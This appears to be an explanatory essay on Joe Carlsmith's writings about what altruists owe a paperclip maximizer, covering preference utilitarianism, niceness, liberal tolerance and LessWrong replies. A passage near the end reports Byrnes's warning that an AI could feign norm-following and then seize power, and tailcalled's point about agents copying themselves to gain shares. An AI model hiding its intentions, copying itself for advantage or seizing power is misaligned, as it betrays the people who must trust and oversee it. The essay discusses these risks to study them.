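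Carlsmith doesn't discuss Harsanyi, but he considers excluding sadistic preferences and calls this arbitrary. Sadists have preferences like everyone else, and the theory was attractive because altruists wouldn't have to impose their will by choosing among other people's wants. Harsanyi's ban is less arbitrary, because he derives it from a motive that most altruists share. If subjectivism is true, however, that motive is still one of the altruist's own attitudes. The ban also wouldn't stop the clippers from getting their paperclip factories, since they have no malice toward anyone. Fehige and Wessels mention a broader rule that ignores all preferences about whether other people get what they want. That rule would exclude Bob's wish for Sally along with the sadists' preferences, but the clippers would still get their factories.

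### How strong is a preference?

These sums depend on how strong we assume the preferences are. Decision theorists usually measure strength by how someone would gamble. If you are indifferent between a pear for certain and a 50% chance of a peach, and getting nothing counts as zero, then a pear is worth half as much to you as a peach. But this only compares your preferences with one another. If we multiply all of one agent's numbers by 1,000, the expected value of every gamble goes up by the same factor, and the agent makes the same choices. So we can't tell from the sadists' gambles whether *s* is 1 or 0.001. If it is 1, then 1,001 sadists outweigh a victim whose *v* is 1,000, but if it is 0.001, their preferences add up to only about 1. Fehige and Wessels note that the same problem arises when either John or Jim could have the only coconut.

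We could put everyone on the same scale by scoring each agent's worst possible world 0 and its best 1. No single fanatic could then outweigh everyone else, but a large enough population of clippers could still get its factories. Oddly, giving Clippy a box of paperclips would also barely raise its score, because its best possible world contains an astronomical number of them.

Harsanyi also proposed that a spectator imagine leading different people's lives and rank those lives against each other, an approach that Adler (2014) revises in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. This is much like the golden rule exercise, except that the spectator also has to compare the results. The comparison may work for John and Jim, who both know what it is to be hungry, but it is much harder to compare a toothache with being an unconscious factory that is one paperclip short. If two spectators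 disagreed, the altruist would have to decide which to trust, and so would again rely on somebody's judgment of what matters.

Carlsmith wouldn't be satisfied even if the victim's preferences outweighed the sadists'. A preference utilitarian who turned the sadists down would still have to count their disappointment as a real loss and apologize to them, and he asks whether that apology would be sincere.

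## What, then, should Clippy get?

In 2021, Carlsmith argued that Clippy should get some paperclips, but not many as a gift. He would make a few when doing so takes few resources, and he would do more for agents he already shares the world with. He thinks Little Billy should very probably get his Xbox. But he won't use resources for paperclips when they could save lives or help build a flourishing future, however many distant clippers would like him to.

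This means accepting that altruists impose their will to some extent. They offer the lives and opportunities they hope others can have, as Johnny Appleseed offers apple trees. Nobody has to accept, but altruists will mostly turn from agents who don't want what they offer to agents who do. Carlsmith admits that this may make them less impartial than they thought, depending on how we define impartiality. Someone who is equally happy to give joy or knowledge to anybody who wants it treats everyone alike in one sense, though Clippy would get little from this.

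Clippy can get more by trading. To take an example that is not Carlsmith's, suppose Clippy owns a wood and plans to clear it for a factory that would make 1,000 paperclips, while you have scrap metal that would make 1,200. If you trade the metal for the wood, Clippy gets 200 more paperclips than it would have made, and the trees stay up. You don't have to value paperclips to make this trade. Clippy also has an interest in peace and in institutions that both sides prefer, and Carlsmith thinks such interests can often give people reason to act on what others would want. But if Clippy were helpless and owned no wood, it would have nothing to trade. Carlsmith doubts that all altruism can be based on such interests, because that approach gives the wrong answers about the powerless.

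### One god or many

Carlsmith compares the normative realist, who looks to one true ranking of worlds for guidance that nobody can fault, to a monotheist, who looks to one true god. Subjectivism is more like polytheism. It has a god of joy, beauty and love, but also gods of paperclips, of stamps, of torture, and of any other ranking of worlds, however arbitrary. Every agent serves some of these gods and not others, and no higher god determines which ones deserve to be served.

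A preference utilitarian starts from the many gods and tries to combine them into one that speaks for everybody. Carlsmith thinks this repeats the monotheist's mistake of looking for a single universal voice, and the result is worse in one way. The realist's god was supposed to be good, but a god assembled from every ranking is only as good as the rankings that happen to exist, so it can demand paperclip factories or suffering in the desert.

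Carlsmith also speculates that some preference utilitarians may want to escape the burden of having a will, so that they can always refuse one agent by pointing to the others. For example, they could tell Clippy that they would love to help, but Staply wouldn't like it. He wonders why such people think everyone else's will is worth serving and their own is worth nothing. A preference utilitarian's own wishes do count, as one set among billions, so his criticism applies more to a temperament than to the theory.

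Polytheists don't have to be at war, because Carlsmith's list includes gods of peace, trade, respect and humility, who want the other gods to get along. But these gods rank no higher than the rest, and an agent that serves only paperclips will honor them only when that leads to more paperclips. Carlsmith calls this his current best guess, and says part of him still sides with the monotheists.

### Altruism or a hobby

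If there is no objective good, curing diseases can start to look like just a personal preference, like collecting stamps or filling the universe with neon pictures of your own face. The worry grows when altruists also help only in the ways they personally favor. Carlsmith asks whether impartial altruism now amounts to this, and he basically answers yes, because the alternatives seem worse.

The blogger nostalgebraist has put a similar worry more harshly. He pictures a man who says he would be waving a different flag if he had been born in another country, then goes off to kill for his own. What the man defends is precious only because it happened to be his. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Response to nostalgebraist*, accepts this as a fair description of moral antirealism and isn't embarrassed by it. If he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value causing pain. He wasn't,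 so he values its absence and will fight for that. But he thinks the soldier is confused to wish he could stop treasuring what he defends, since people don't wish to give up what they care about most. Byrnes shows that a subjectivist can be wholehearted, but so can a stamp collector, so this doesn't answer the question about hobbies.

Carlsmith first points out that people generally want you to cure their diseases, while hardly anyone wants the neon faces. Even Clippy is usually glad not to die. This matters in practice, because an altruist on Earth today will seldom meet anyone whose wishes are as strange as Clippy's. But the point depends on who is around. In a population of clippers, most would want you to make paperclips, and Carlsmith has already said that he wouldn't devote himself to that. So wide support can't be what makes an act altruistic unless he goes back to adding up everyone's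 preferences.

Carlsmith finds a deeper difference at the boundary between one's own mind and everything outside it. We easily treat what lies outside as less real. As Carlsmith hazily recalls, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought practical reason couldn't cross this boundary, and so never reconciled egoism with utilitarianism. Someone who cares what happens to a stranger, even though they will never find out, has crossed it. Trying to be impartial then means trying to treat equally real things as equally real, and Carlsmith finds the case for altruism clearest when the world seems most real to him.

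He concedes that this isn't unique to altruists. A tyrant who wants to be remembered in the history books cares about a world he won't see. Clippy wants actual paperclips, and would presumably refuse a machine that only made it believe they existed. Even a hedonistic egoist ranks whole worlds, though only by his own pleasure. So the reply works fairly well against the egoist but not at all against Clippy. An altruist differs from Clippy in wanting things to go well *for* other people.

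### Giving other people's wishes some weight

Carlsmith returned to Clippy on 16 January 2024 in *Being nicer than Clippy*, part of a series about how agents with different values should relate to one another. He was responding to a way of talking about AI risk, associated with Yudkowsky, in which humans and paperclip maximizers can seem to be the same sort of agent with different tastes. Utilitarians have some reason to worry about the resemblance, because human bodies turn atoms into pleasure inefficiently, and a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would, at least in theory, replace them with something more efficient.

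Yudkowsky once asked the podcast host Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society includes something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't just slaughter them all on his way out. Carlsmith calls this niceness, which means giving the preferences of others some weight of their own. To a nice agent, the aliens' wish not to die is already a reason not to kill them, and their other preferences are a reason to help them on their own terms when that takes little effort. Niceness doesn't require anyone to adopt the aliens' goals, especially if those goals are evil and not merely pointless.

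This position falls between hedonism, which gives Bob's wish for Sally no weight in itself, and preference utilitarianism, which gives weight only to wishes. Carlsmith doesn't say how much weight a nice agent should give, and the simplest formula would bring back the problem of the distant clippers. Suppose you value a flourishing future 1,000 units more than paperclip factories, and you add in other people's preferences after multiplying the strength of each by 0.01. If *N* clippers each want the factories with strength 1, the factories win once 0.01*N* > 1,000, or when there are more than 100,000 clippers. A steeper discount only raises the number needed. So niceness can't simply mean adding in others' preferences at a discount. Much of Carlsmith's essay is about respecting people with different values in another way, by leaving them some space of their own.

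### Neighbors who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines a society much like ours with one extra group, the humans-who-like-paperclips, which arose in the sixties. Its members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips. They stack the boxes neatly in their backyards, and the richer members own warehouses.

It isn't clear that anyone has a problem here. Down the street, Alicia listens to noise music, Jim watches trashy television while drunk, and Maria collects stamps. A liberal, in the political philosopher's sense, leaves them alone unless they are breaking laws or hurting anybody. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". Many theories of value are meddling because they apply to the whole world, including what Jim does in his living room. In a lecture at Stanford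 later that year, Carlsmith put the liberal view more bluntly, saying that your backyard is still yours even if you could have a far better hobby.

Parents may not abuse their children even in their own homes, and Carlsmith expects a similar rule for digital minds that people could make suffer on a home computer. He notes that when we feel entitled to intervene in someone's home, it is often because someone inside is already violating a boundary. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans decide to intervene by force against aliens who eat their own conscious children. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who made paperclips and caused no suffering, Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though he likes fun much more than paperclips.

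In the harder version of the case, the group's members are smarter and better coordinated than everyone else. All their trades are honest and leave both sides better off, and within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined. Suppose we somehow know that they will keep respecting the law. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard, enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

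Carlsmith calls this outcome "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he insists that it is bad in a different way from one in which the paperclip-lovers kill everyone and take their things. You may use force against killers that you may not use against others. If five people break into your house to murder you, you may kill all five if you have to, but you may not run over five people on the road because you need to reach a hospital. A dispute about distant galaxies that nobody owns is more like two countries racing to settle empty land. You can compete hard, but you can't treat the other side as invaders, and if you attack them to get more joy and beauty into the universe, you are the aggressor. Carlsmith adds that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for violence, the more we are asking for either violence or uniformity.

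Some readers on LessWrong doubted the set-up. One, Q Home, asked how consensual the trades are if everybody can see where they lead and other groups object. The question is fair, because a trade can suit both parties and still leave others with less of the future. Carlsmith doesn't address it, and he leaves open how heavily a liberal society may tax its rich paperclippers.

Slimepriestess objected to the paperclips themselves. We can often appreciate something in values we don't share. Mozart, for example, might have loved electronic dance music, or hated it and still recognized a fellow musician. A music maximizer would be much easier to live with than a paperclip maximizer and, in her view, more likely to exist. Another commenter, oligo, observed that *human* paperclip-lovers would have rival sects, favorite brands and heroes of the movement, and would still care somewhat about friends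 and physical comfort.

Carlsmith agrees that "maximize paperclips" is an unfortunate cartoon. In the lecture, he explains the thought behind it. Most ways of arranging the matter in a room are neither good nor bad, and the same is probably true of a future that nobody steers towards something good. He calls this a hazy intuition. If Slimepriestess is right, actual futures shaped by alien values may waste much less than the paperclip future does, but that wouldn't settle what to give Clippy.

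### Where the boundaries lie, and who keeps to them

According to RogerDearnaley, utilitarians don't need a separate doctrine of tolerance, because what they maximize already includes how much people enjoy their paperclips and how much they value doing as they like at home. He would let the paperclip-lovers have what they want as long as this doesn't massively reduce anyone else's utility. In a plain sum, though, a million neighbors who each find the boxes slightly annoying could outweigh one devoted collector, even though none of them loses much. If the collector is still safe, it is because of Dearnaley's added condition, which looks much like the liberal's limit.

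Another commenter, tailcalled, thinks that boundaries can't settle what Clippy should get. Parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, all against the child's will, and we distinguish this from abuse by whether it harms the child, not by whose space it intrudes on. If a powerful AI enforced boundaries, people would learn to describe whatever they wanted as a violation. Someone could also make vast numbers of copies of the simplest being whose boundaries count. Suppose one of ten agents with equal shares makes 90 copies of itself. If all 100 then get equal shares, it and its copies hold 91%, up from 10%.

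xpym replied that liberalism has always had such troubles, and is still the best known way of handling clashing values short of war. That is a reasonable defense of liberalism in general, but it doesn't deal with the copies. A rule that copies must live off their maker's share would remove the gain, at the cost of treating each copy as something less than a full member of society. Carlsmith claims only that we have some ethic of this kind, and he says plainly that it isn't a settled one. He doesn't think it is neutral either. Tolerating paperclips and forbidding torture chambers means relying on particular human values about where to draw the line.

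Clippy might not return the favor. Seth Herd warns that tolerance will get us killed in many situations where the other side isn't tolerant. Byrnes, commenting on the same essay, notes that an agent that cares only about the distant future can maintain a reputation for following norms while that is useful, then seize power when it can get away with it. It might not even need allies if it can copy itself. In his reply to nostalgebraist, Byrnes distinguishes cooperation from kindness. Companies don't care about one another's profits for their own sake, but they routinely work together using contracts, escrow and audited accounts. You could make the deal over the wood with a Clippy that cares nothing for you, as long as Clippy would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

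Byrnes wasn't sure how AIs could verify each other's intentions. Carl Shulman suggested that two of them could openly build a third, designed to carry out their agreement, and take turns handing it their resources in small amounts. This would help if both parties could build and inspect such a system, but humans dealing with a much smarter Clippy may not be able to. Carlsmith says that liberalism needs hard power to defend itself, and that its practical benefits depend largely on the parties being roughly equal in strength. The objection is strong against trusting unknown agents but weaker against tolerating the neighbors with the boxes, since Carlsmith stipulated that they will obey the law.

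Carlsmith doesn't think niceness and boundaries are enough to ensure a good future. Everyone could obey the law and respect every right in a world that has lost love, joy and even consciousness. People who care about these things therefore also need enough power to preserve them or, in the earlier essay's terms, still have to fight for their gods.

### Deciding later

Yudkowsky once proposed that a very advanced AI should do what humanity would want if everyone were better informed and had reflected, to the extent that people would then agree. Carlsmith argues that the reasons for consulting all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, would also apply to AIs with different values that already share the world with us. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, replied that we have a reason not to share power with AIs yet, because our descendants might study ethics for millions of years,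 find out what is right, and discover that they had given most of the universe away. If we keep it, we can always share it later.

Carlsmith answered that the programmers of such an AI could say the same about everybody else. They could empower only themselves at first and promise to share with the rest of humanity if sharing turned out to be right. Anyone who finds it outrageous to exclude humans this way needs to explain why it is acceptable to exclude AIs.

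Wei Dai's explanation was that programmers who refused to share would provoke conflict, because other people wouldn't trust them. He added that small groups that try to solve morality alone have a poor record, while humanity as a whole has made philosophical progress over a long time. He also distinguished between letting people keep the power they have and giving AIs more power than they have. These differences are real, but they depend on circumstances. Refusing to share with AIs that already held some power could also provoke conflict, and Wei Dai told another commenter that he would reconsider if AIs showed that they could make philosophical progress and not merely persuade people.

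He added that morality may be partly or wholly subjective. If so, he expects AIs to reach different conclusions from ours however good they are at philosophy, and he thinks the right thing to do, from our perspective, would be to follow ours. A subjectivist can agree, but if idealized values also differ among humans, as Carlsmith thinks they might, each person could use the same reasoning to follow their own conclusions over everyone else's.
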